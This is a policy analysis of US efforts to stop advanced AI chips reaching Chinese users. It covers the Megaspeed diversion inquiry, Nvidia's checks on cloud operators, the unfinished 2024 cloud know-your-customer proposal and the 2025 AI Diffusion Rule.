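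Other accounts do not match the filings. CNA's *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) calls Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, the controlling shareholder. According to Reuters, she stopped being managing director in November 2023, but *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes her as chief executive in mid-2025. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) to the Commerce Secretary names James Tan, a Singaporean living in Shanghai, as chief executive. The letter, which relies on a New York Times investigation, also says that most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China.

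If Megaspeed was in effect headquartered in China, its own purchases needed a license under the headquarters test, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. A supplier that saw only the Singaporean filings could easily have concluded that Megaspeed was not headquartered in China.

Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. Cotton's letter puts Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2 percent of an American company's worldwide data center sales in 2024. That company is Nvidia, whose data center business took in about $115 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. The purchases therefore came to a little under $2.3 billion, which is fairly consistent with the growth in Megaspeed's assets.

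It is less clear who paid for Megaspeed's hardware. AsiaOne reports that the company spent only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. If that is right, Megaspeed must have obtained nearly all of its hardware on credit or with somebody else's money. But the figure may come from misreading accounts kept in thousands of dollars, in which case the company spent about $845 million.

### What the authorities have examined

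The Commerce Department began looking at Megaspeed in 2024 after its own monitoring raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, US officials inspected Megaspeed in Singapore with local police and interviewed Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list the same month.

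The New York Times published its investigation that October. According to Cotton's summary, reporters found nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and some of the chips had come through a subsidiary of Inspur, the Chinese server maker on the Entity List. US officials had also found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. Singapore's police then confirmed they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law, and a year later the home affairs ministry said the investigation was continuing.

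The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department said in a joint statement about the case on 17 November 2026 that inaccurate information was circulating. They confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation. Six days later, BIS moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, with a presumption of denial for everything covered by the EAR.

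BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. As Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out, BIS did not say that a diversion had occurred. A risk is much easier to establish than a crime. The Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no public charges or court filings as of 1 December. The US government has therefore not publicly found that any of Megaspeed's chips reached China.

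One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*. It may be the shell company through which Alibaba reportedly dealt with Megaspeed, in which case BIS listed a tenant as well as an operator.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and any supplier that checked the company's name against the Entity List during those months would have found nothing. BIS had added nobody to the list between October 2025 and mid-2026, according to *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS warns that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buyers keep moving to new intermediaries.

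### Nvidia's site visits and Megaspeed's denials

In October 2025, Nvidia told reporters that its staff had again visited several Megaspeed sites and found a small commercial cloud that US export rules allow. It said it had no reason to believe chips had been diverted. By then, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for about four months. A cautious supplier might stop selling during an investigation even if it has found nothing wrong, but the public statement alone made Nvidia seem more confident than it was.

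A visit can show that a building has working servers on a certain day. To find out whether chips are missing, inspectors need to compare the serial numbers of everything the company bought with those of everything in its racks, checking all its sites at about the same time. Otherwise, an operator could show the same servers twice. Nvidia has not said how many chips its staff counted or what share of Megaspeed's purchases they saw.

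Megaspeed says it complies with US and local law. On 12 November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census is the right way to check for missing chips, but the law firm works for Megaspeed, so outsiders will learn little unless it publishes results detailed enough for Nvidia or BIS to compare with sales records.

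### Why lawful rental and diversion look alike

An operator's honesty and its customers' identity are separate questions. If Nvidia had known for certain that Alibaba was Megaspeed's tenant, it would have known who was using the chips in the racks, but nothing about any chips that had been removed. An honest operator can account for every chip and still be wrong about who owns the Singaporean company it signed a contract with.

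Before November 2026, legal rental also gave smugglers a good cover story. A small company in Southeast Asia that ordered thousands of accelerators for Chinese customers might once have made a supplier suspicious, but such an order had an ordinary explanation after operators such as Aolani had built real businesses renting to those customers.

| What an outsider sees | If the operator rents the chips out | If the operator diverts them |
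|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty offices | A cloud company needs few office staff | The company exists mainly to place orders |
| Chips still in boxes | The data center lacks power or cooling | The chips are waiting to go to China |
| Little revenue for so much hardware | The chips arrived late in the year | Some chips are not there to rent |
| Chinese customers behind a large order | They will use the chips remotely | They will receive the chips |

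Megaspeed's accounts are consistent with either column. Renting out $3 billion of hardware, or about 69,000 Blackwells, at $2 per chip per hour would bring in $1.2 billion a year. Megaspeed earned about a quarter of that in 2024, but a company that received most of its chips in the second half of the year could easily earn that little.

Electricity use is better evidence because it is hard to fake. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need up to about 10 megawatts before cooling. A host government or utility can compare the power an operator uses with the number of servers it claims to run. Idle servers use less power, though, so low power use is a reason to inspect a site but doesn't prove that chips are missing.

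An operator can make far more money by diverting chips than by renting them out. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *NVIDIA ограничила сотрудничество облачных провайдеров с Китаем* (2026) that a set of B300 accelerators sold in China for about $2.8 million. Its official price was $600,000, which suggests a server with eight chips. Renting out eight Blackwells would bring in about $640,000 over five years, before the cost of power and buildings, based on the low end of the rates implied by Tencent's reported contract.

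### The 51 percent requirement

On 3 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Nvidia had set no such requirement before. The requirement applied only to new contracts, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). ServerNews adds that it covered all of Nvidia's cloud customers, not just those in Asia.

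Nvidia passed the requirement on orally, through its sales staff and regional teams. The Financial Times based its report on five sources, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied their account. Nvidia may have avoided putting the requirement in writing because it also sells chips in China, where the government could treat a written limit as discrimination. When journalists asked about the report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

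It is unclear what the 51 percent measures, because no text has been published. Stan's article refers to services, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) refers to revenue, and CNBC's later account refers to the number of GPUs. The difference can decide whether an operator complies. For example, if an operator rents 6,000 chips to a Chinese company at $2 an hour each on a long contract, and 4,000 to smaller customers at $3.50, the Chinese company has 60 percent of the chips but provides only 46 percent of the revenue.

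Whichever measure Nvidia uses, it limits a share rather than an amount. Aolani has one dominant tenant, so it would have to find an equal amount of business elsewhere before it could sign a similar contract. The limit would hardly affect a large American cloud company. ServerNews reports that Tencent has agreed to rent 100,000 advanced accelerators from Oracle, nearly three times as many as in ByteDance's planned Aolani cluster. Oracle could probably supply all of them and stay well within the limit, because it has very large American customers.

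Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* notes that operators would have to track how much of their business is Chinese, but the reports do not describe an audit or explain whether a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese. If Nvidia goes by the name on the contract, a tenant can get around the limit with a shell company like the one Alibaba reportedly used.

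Nvidia later asked for more information. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a report by The Information that cloud companies must now give Nvidia a list of their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Such lists would let Nvidia compare what different cloud companies report about the same customer, which no single cloud company can do. They would also help Nvidia decide, for purely commercial reasons, which cloud companies to favor.

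### How operators reacted

A Singaporean company told the Financial Times that the limit would "definitely hurt business" if Nvidia enforced it strictly, because customers without links to China were hard to find. The "if" suggests that the operator was not sure Nvidia would.

The limit soon mattered less, because some chip sellers refused to sell to operators with any Chinese tenants once the BIS rule was in force. Asian data centers began looking for American customers, and operators and dealers put thousands of B300s up for sale, according to Stan. B300 rental prices fell by about 7 percent in a month. That was a small drop for a market losing some of its biggest customers, but data centers already serving Chinese companies had until February 2027 to get a license, so much of their capacity had probably not become available yet.

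### What a supplier can know and enforce

Nvidia can ask a buyer about its owners, funding and tenants. Once the chips are installed, Nvidia depends on the operator for access to the building, the contracts and the login records. When it sells through a server builder, it may have no contract with the operator. This is presumably why investigators asked about indirect sales to Megaspeed as well as direct ones.

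Nvidia's main sanction against a cloud customer is to refuse its next order. Operators that want to keep growing have to take this threat seriously, but those that already have enough chips can ignore it. Nvidia also has little control over resale, and buyers of second-hand B300s never have to deal with the company.

Some evidence suggests that Nvidia's checks work when it uses them. ServerNews writes that Nvidia drew up a "white list" of companies that had passed its checks against diversion to China, which cut the number of its Asian customers by more than half and reduced smuggling. This also pushed Chinese companies toward renting chips, which increased demand for the services of the Nvidia customers that kept their chips.

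With Megaspeed, Nvidia seems to have acted only after the government did. Its no-sell decision came a month after the request for records, and there is no public sign that its own checks had raised an alarm while it was selling Megaspeed more than $2 billion of hardware. (Cotton's letter has Megaspeed ending the orders itself, as Malaysia and Singapore began cracking down on smuggling.)

Nvidia's later dealings with the investigators are in dispute. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had given permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) connects the call with the end of the Commerce Department's work on the case. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". The Justice Department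 also requested and received the case, which could explain the halt without any influence from Nvidia.

According to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Nobody has shown publicly that the relationship affected Nvidia's checks. It was still a serious conflict of interest, because Nvidia had publicly vouched for Megaspeed, which Alice Huang had helped to run.

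Senator Elizabeth Warren had already questioned Nvidia's assurances in a June 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She cited criminal cases in which prosecutors alleged that defendants diverted $510 million of servers and exported or tried to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. These cases are a reason to doubt that Nvidia's checks reliably catch such schemes, though they do not show that the company knew of them.

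Nvidia earns money on a chip whether the buyer rents it to a Chinese company, rents it to an American one or smuggles it. It also argues publicly that the United States benefits when clouds around the world run on American chips. But Nvidia risks penalties if it sells carelessly, and that risk grew when the November rule set out the due diligence suppliers must do. Every scandal also makes stricter controls more likely. The 51 percent limit may have been an attempt to prevent such controls, since it came less than two weeks before BIS announced its rule.

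Strict checks also cost Nvidia little at the moment, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. If it turns one operator away, it can sell the chips to another. If supply catches up, turning away a customer the size of Megaspeed will cost Nvidia about 2 percent of its data center sales.

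## The 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify their customers

Nvidia can tighten or drop its checks on cloud companies at any time. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a legal requirement for American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. Such requirements are known by the banking term "know your customer", or KYC. The proposal was a poor fit for accelerator rental, partly because it grew out of an order about hackers.

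### From hackers to AI training

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. The order, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency...* (Trump, 2021), described foreign hackers who rented servers from American cloud companies and switched to new servers before investigators could get the records. Foreign resellers of American cloud services made the hackers harder to trace.

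The order gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of foreign account holders. Commerce also had to propose a way to cut off foreign customers, or whole countries, that used American servers for hacking.

Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The EAR govern items, so BIS had concluded in 2009 that they did not cover renting out computing capacity. IEEPA also covers services, so Commerce could use it to regulate a rental even if no chip was shipped.

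Commerce missed the deadline. In September 2021, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) asked the public how to carry out the order and received 21 comments. It did not propose a rule until more than two years later.

President Biden added AI to the project in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, five days after BIS published its second chip rule. American providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They would also have to make their foreign resellers check identities and report such training. Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a single large cluster.

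### Egan and Heim's scheme and the example of banks

In October 2023, Egan and Heim approached the same idea through export controls. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) pointed out that Chinese customers could use controlled chips through the cloud without formal oversight. There is no public evidence that the White House drew on the paper, and Microsoft had already proposed something similar.

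Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which they thought would cost American cloud providers business while China built its own capacity or rented elsewhere. They also saw an advantage in renting out computing power over selling chips. The United States cannot take back an exported chip, but a cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can end the service at any time. Egan and Heim wanted the government to learn who was using large amounts of computing power, and then to restrict particular customers where it found a risk.

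Their scheme would apply only above a threshold, which they suggested setting at the compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4. Outside estimates put that at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 100 days' work for INF's cluster in Jakarta. A provider could work out a customer's total from its bills:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

The provider knows everything in this calculation except utilization. On H100s, a customer would reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, or 22 million at 25 percent. This uncertainty matters little if Egan and Heim are right that nearly all customers would be either far below the threshold or well above it. They suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the provider could finish its checks before the customer reached it.

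Egan and Heim took the general design from banking. American banks must identify their customers and the people who own or control them, examine risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim drew several warnings from the history of bank reporting rules. Regulators did not enforce the rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then learned to split up their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring.

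An AI developer could try the same trick by splitting small experiments or the running of finished models among several clouds, but it could not easily split one large training run. To detect this, providers would have to compare customer lists, which might raise antitrust problems. Egan and Heim mention a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest.

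Shell companies were another worry. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to report their owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it easier to identify who owned a shell company. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule.

The paper also recommended amending the EAR to require providers to get a license before supplying above-threshold compute to anyone on the Entity List. Commerce's proposal omitted this recommendation and differed from Egan and Heim's scheme in other ways.

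| | Banks | Egan and Heim's scheme | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to identify | Customers and their beneficial owners | Customers above a compute threshold and their beneficial owners | All foreign customers and their beneficial owners |
| What to report | Suspicious activity and large cash transactions | Customers that match a high-risk profile | Large training runs by foreign persons |
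| Whom to refuse | People under sanctions, among others | Entity List parties without a license | Customers that Commerce bars for hacking |

Egan and Heim proposed asking a few large customers many questions, including who their directors were, what they wanted the compute for and whether they had strong links to a country of concern. Commerce proposed collecting less information from far more customers. The two approaches are compatible, and Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for everyone under Trump's order and thorough ones for customers above the threshold.

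### What providers would have had to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024, with the same title as Trump's order. It placed the rule outside the EAR, among Commerce's regulations on the security of information technology.

At the center was a written customer identification program. Each American provider would design its own to suit its size and risks, but every program had to collect the following from foreign customers before opening an account:

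- the customer's name, address and, for a company, the country whose law it was formed under
- the places from which the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit (which a provider could only record as the customer used the service)

Trump's order had also called for national identification numbers. Commerce dropped them as too burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

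For a corporate customer, the provider also had to identify and verify each beneficial owner, meaning any individual who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it. Providers could use documents or other methods, as long as they reasonably believed they knew the customer's true identity. Each program had to explain when the provider would refuse, restrict or close an account because it could not form that belief. Providers had to keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

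These requirements are better suited to finding hackers than to finding Chinese-owned tenants. They did not include the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters, on which the chip rules depend. If Alibaba had come to an American provider through a shell like the one it reportedly used with Megaspeed, the provider would have recorded a Singaporean address and the names of the individuals in control. A listed company with many shareholders may have no 25 percent owner, and Commerce was still asking the public how to define "substantial control." A careful provider would probably have come across Alibaba's name while tracing the owners, but would not have been required to record it.

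The proposal required foreign resellers of American cloud services to have their own customer identification programs. The American provider had to collect information about these programs, send Commerce a copy within ten days if asked, and drop a reseller within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed a problem.

Providers would have had to certify their customer identification programs to Commerce every year, stating how many customers they had, listing their foreign resellers and giving details of any foreign accounts they had failed to verify. But Commerce did not ask how much computing power went to customers from each country, so it could not have used the certificates to determine how much China rents from American clouds.

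A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it ran a good enough program to prevent abuse of its service. Commerce would consider how well the provider detected warning signs, whether it helped the police and whether it shared information with other providers. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs.

### Reports on training runs and the power to bar customers

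A provider would have to report a training run within 15 days of the deal or of learning about the run. A foreign reseller would have the same time to tell its American supplier, which would then have to inform Commerce within 30 days of the deal. Each report would identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, estimate the number of operations, and give the start and end dates and the type of accelerator. It would also describe any security breaches in the previous four years and how the customer protected the model's weights.

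The reporting duty applied to deals that "could result" in a large enough model, and "knowledge" had the same broad meaning as in the EAR. So an operator that leased a huge cluster to a known AI developer could not have avoided reporting just because nobody had told it how the chips would be used. The duty covered only training, so a customer could have run finished models on any number of chips without triggering a report.

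Commerce left the compute threshold out of the rule, planning to publish the technical criteria separately and update them as technology changed. If it had kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, few of the known Chinese rentals would have reached it quickly. INF's cluster would need more than 16 months at 40 percent utilization to perform that many operations, while ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia could do so in 32 days.

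The rule's strongest provisions were the "special measures" from Trump's order. The Secretary of Commerce could bar American providers from serving a particular foreign person, or foreign persons in a particular country, or could set conditions on their accounts. The Secretary first had to consult other departments and find reasonable grounds to believe that the person, or a significant number of people in the country, used American cloud services for hacking or supplied them to hackers. A measure lapsed after a year unless the Secretary extended it.

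Violations would carry the usual IEEPA penalties. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher, so a violation involving a $1 billion lease could bring a $2 billion fine. Individuals who willfully broke the rule would risk up to 20 years in prison.

### Objections and replies

The public commented twice, first on questions Commerce asked in 2021 and then on the proposed rule. Commerce answered the first comments in the 2024 proposal. An agency normally answers comments on a proposed rule when it issues the final rule, but Commerce did not issue one, so it never formally answered the later objections.

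Many commenters in 2021 expected substantial costs. Commerce replied that providers could adapt their programs to their own risks, and that American resellers could adopt their supplier's program. It estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, a range too wide to be of much use. For the low figure, Commerce assumed that 20 companies would each open 100 accounts a year that needed checking, at 20 minutes and $39 per account. That is only 2,000 new foreign accounts a year for the whole American cloud industry, which is hard to believe. For the high figure, it assumed that every American telecommunications reseller would be affected, though it admitted that most probably do not resell cloud services. Neither figure includes the costs to foreign resellers. Egan and Heim expected their own scheme to cost little, because it would apply to only a few customers of a few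 large providers.

i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for companies that run the internet's infrastructure, had "grave concerns" about privacy. It argued that the rule would harm internet users around the world who value the security of their personal and commercial information. Commerce had already considered European and Californian privacy law after the first round. It said it had tried to keep the rule consistent with such laws, which either did not protect the information in question or had an exemption that applied. This did not address the practical worry that providers would have to question Americans too, because they could not otherwise tell which customers were foreign.

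Others doubted that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the goal of keeping hackers off American clouds but called the proposed solutions ineffective. Some of the 2021 comments had also doubted identity checks, saying that hackers were clever enough to get around them. That is probably true of someone with a stolen credit card who needs a few servers for a week, but it is less convincing for an AI developer that wants thousands of accelerators for months. Egan and Heim note that such customers usually negotiate with a sales team, and that providers already vet them to make sure they can pay.

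Commenters also warned that foreign customers would leave for non-American clouds if Commerce could cut them off. Commerce replied that it had tried to limit the cost to American business, and the proposal required the Secretary to consider competitive harm before choosing a special measure. But the identity checks alone might have driven away some customers, especially Chinese companies that preferred not to identify themselves. By 2024 these companies had many other suppliers. Egan and Heim also expected this problem and thought the United States should persuade allies to adopt similar rules.

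Without a compute threshold, providers were unsure which training runs they would have to report. Under the proposal, a deal could become reportable partway through if changes to the training gave the provider reason to think the model would meet the criteria.

### An American cloud with a Chinese customer

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia from an American cloud provider. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have to establish that the customer is foreign, collect the required information, trace the beneficial owners and verify what it finds. It would also keep a record of the IP addresses from which the customer's engineers log in, some of which may be in Beijing.

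A provider that had done its checks properly could then have rented chips to the customer for years. The proposal did not prohibit a rental because the customer was Chinese, because its parent company could not have bought the same chips abroad, or even because it was on the Entity List.

Commerce would probably not have received a training report either. At 40 percent utilization, the 1,000 chips could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over three months, but they would take eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

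The Secretary could have used special measures to stop the rental. The Secretary might have had little trouble showing that a significant number of people in China use American servers for hacking, and could then have barred all customers located there. But the Singapore subsidiary is not in China, so Commerce would have had to show that it was acting on behalf of someone who was. Using an anti-hacking power to keep commercial AI developers off American chips would also have invited a court challenge.

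The proposal would still have been an improvement, because American providers at the time had no reason to ask about a customer's nationality. With identity records, investigators would at least have known whom to ask about.

### An Indonesian operator with its own chips

The proposal would not have changed INF's deal with Indosat. It applied to American providers, meaning US citizens and residents, companies formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. Indosat is none of these. It also owned its racks and ran them in Jakarta, so it was not reselling an American company's service. Aivres, which sold Indosat the servers, is a California company, but selling hardware is not providing a cloud service.

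Whether the 2024 proposal applied depended on who ran the cloud or where the machines were. The chips' American origin, which would have mattered under the EAR, made no difference.

Some of the 2021 comments argued that Trump's order did not extend to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and Commerce agreed to leave them out. The proposal covered an American company's foreign branch because a branch is legally part of the company. It did not cover a Malaysian subsidiary that owned its servers and signed its own contracts, even if the American parent owned all of it.

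| Who rents out the chips | Identity checks | Reports on large training runs |
|---|---|---|
| American company, in the United States or through a foreign branch | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign company reselling an American cloud's capacity | Yes, as its supplier requires | Yes, through its supplier |
| Foreign subsidiary of an American company, with its own servers | No | No |
| Foreign company with no American parent and its own servers | No | No |

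Most of the Chinese leases that journalists have documented belong in the last row. Indosat, Datasection and Aolani are foreign operators with their own chips, and together they account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in leases and plans of known size. The proposal might have covered the cluster that Oracle reportedly runs for ByteDance in Johor, depending on which Oracle company owned the servers and signed the contract.

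Egan and Heim expected American rules to matter worldwide because American companies dominated the cloud. That was reasonable in 2023, when smaller Asian operators had not yet built clusters of this size. Even then, the proposal would have encouraged a Chinese customer seeking anonymity to choose an operator like Indosat.

### What became of the proposal

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024), and Biden left office without a final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalized in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* when it last collected a copy in March 2025. There is no public sign that Commerce has finalized the rule since. King, who estimated China's rented compute in May 2026, knew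 of no reports from cloud companies to the government about that compute. A proposed rule has no legal force, so in late 2026 American providers still had no duty under it to identify foreign customers.

Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of the two on which the proposal was based, on 20 January 2025. This removed the presidential instruction behind the reports on training runs. There is no sign that he revoked the other, his own order of 2021. *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 presidential message to Congress printed by the U.S. House of Representatives, still cites it.

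Commerce could therefore still require identity checks from American providers. It would probably have to propose the rule again, because the 2024 text combines the two orders and relies on Biden's to impose duties on foreign resellers. Trump's order mentions people who sublet a service, which might be enough to restore some of those duties.

BIS has since made customer checks a condition of some chip sales. In November 2026, it used the EAR to restrict remote access by controlling the chips in foreign data centers. These controls cover operators like Indosat, which the 2024 proposal could not cover, but Chinese customers of data centers in the United States remain largely outside both measures.

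## Conditions attached to chip sales, 2025 to January 2026

The 2024 proposal did not cover Indosat because it is not an American cloud provider, but Indosat needed American chips to serve INF Tech. BIS can therefore attach conditions to chip sales and refuse further sales to a buyer that violates them. It tried to do this worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but dropped the rule that May and issued guidance for suppliers. In January 2026, it attached conditions on remote use to sales of Nvidia's H200 to China.

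### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. Its central provision required a license for the faster tier of accelerators in every country.

Companies based in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Australia and Taiwan, could still receive chips in those countries without a license if they made certain promises. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies with a parent there. Everyone else, including operators in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia that had been buying freely, faced limits on quantity. They could be approved as a "validated end user", which let a data center company receive chips without a license for each shipment.

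| Way to obtain chips | Who could use it | Limit | Condition on renting them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for allied countries | Companies located and headquartered in the 19 listed countries | None | No training of the largest closed models for customers from outside the list |
| Exception for small orders | Companies with no D:5 or Macau location or parent | 26.9 million TPP a year (1,700 H100s) | None specific to renting |
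| Ordinary license | The same companies | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 (50,000 H100s) | None in the rule, though BIS could add one |
| Universal validated end user | Companies headquartered in the 19 countries | A quarter of the company's compute outside the list, and 7 percent in any one country there | As for allied countries |
| National validated end user | Companies headquartered anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau | 5.06 billion TPP per country by 2027 (320,000 H100s) | As for allied countries, plus customer lists for BIS |

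Because BIS set the limits in TPP, buyers of faster chips would have reached them with fewer chips. A Blackwell has about 40,000 TPP, so the small-order exception covered only about 670. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) calculated in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* that one cloud company could use up a country's whole allocation with a cluster of 20,000 Blackwells. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls the design an admission that BIS could not police every data center. BIS instead tried to limit the surplus computing power that might reach China.

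Validated end users had to use the security controls that the US government requires of clouds holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Their server rooms could not have windows, and they had to vet anyone who entered unescorted. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and open their records to inspection. Applicants for national status had to explain how they could show that their chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

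According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the company that owned the chips had to apply and, if it could not vouch for everything itself, name any other companies involved in running the data center. BIS would also have examined Chinese influence over the applicant, which might have caused trouble for Indosat because CK Hutchison of Hong Kong is one of its two main owners.

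### What the rule required of cloud operators

Renting out a chip was still not an export under the Diffusion Rule. BIS instead controlled one thing a renter could produce, the weights of a very large model. ECCN 4E091 covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold would rise if someone published a model trained with more. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on restricted chips. If ByteDance had trained such a model in Johor, it would have needed a license to copy the weights to Beijing, and BIS would normally have refused.

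Cloud operators' duties followed from this control. An operator that helped train such a model for a customer headquartered outside the 19 countries had to treat the deal as a red flag, the EAR's term for a warning sign that calls for further inquiry. It was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights. If so, the operator had to apply for any necessary license or tell the customer to get one.

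The duty was stricter for validated end users and buyers under the allied-country exception, who could not rent out machines for this kind of training to a customer from outside the list unless BIS agreed. But BIS expressly allowed validated end users to rent out machines for inference or sell access to finished models. It wrote that this would change only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources", presumably so that foreign data centers would not be at a disadvantage to American ones.

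Press accounts often make the rule sound broader than it was. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, describes the rule as designed to close the rental gap. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* goes further, saying the rule would have treated overseas leases as indirect violations of the export ban. A legal commentary in The National Law Review first says the rule attempted to prohibit IaaS access for Chinese AI development, then says, more accurately, that it restricted "certain IaaS services".

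Tan is closer to the text when he writes that the Biden administration took "some limited steps" on cloud access. Patel and colleagues thought the administration deliberately kept those steps limited because the United States could easily cut Chinese companies off later if they depended on American clouds.

### How the rule would have affected the known rentals

Few Chinese tenants would have reached the training threshold, which was the same one as in Biden's executive order. Reaching it in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization, and INF's cluster was much smaller. The rule also exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped Alibaba from openly releasing a Qwen model of any size. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was large enough for the condition to matter if ByteDance did not publish the weights.

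The quantity limits would probably have affected renting more than the conditions on training did. INF's 2,304 Blackwells have about 92 million TPP, more than three times the small-order limit. Indosat would have needed a license or validated status for them, and BIS could have asked about the tenant. But the chips would have used only 12 percent of Indonesia's allocation, and BIS had promised to presume approval for sales within that allocation.

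ByteDance's 36,000 Blackwells have about 1.44 billion TPP, nearly twice Malaysia's three-year allocation. Aolani would therefore have needed to become a national validated end user, which would have required naming ByteDance to BIS. By October 2026, DayOne's Nusajaya campus had more than twice the computing power that one national validated end user could have installed in Malaysia. Several such companies could each have had an allowance there, but growth on that scale would have required BIS's approval.

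Operators could have found ways around some of these limits. Patel and colleagues expected smugglers to keep buying in small quantities through shell companies, though with more paperwork than before. They also objected that clouds would have to track what their largest clusters were doing, which would effectively outlaw confidential computing. This objection is too strong for most customers, because an operator can recognize a lease far too small for a restricted training run. But an operator would have had to inspect the workload of a tenant with tens of thousands of chips, or trust the tenant's claim to be running only finished models.

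If synthetic data from a closed model accounted for more than a tenth of the training operations, the rule also required the developer to add the operations used to generate that data. Patel and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure this reliably. It would have been even harder for an operator, because the tenant might have generated the data on another company's machines.

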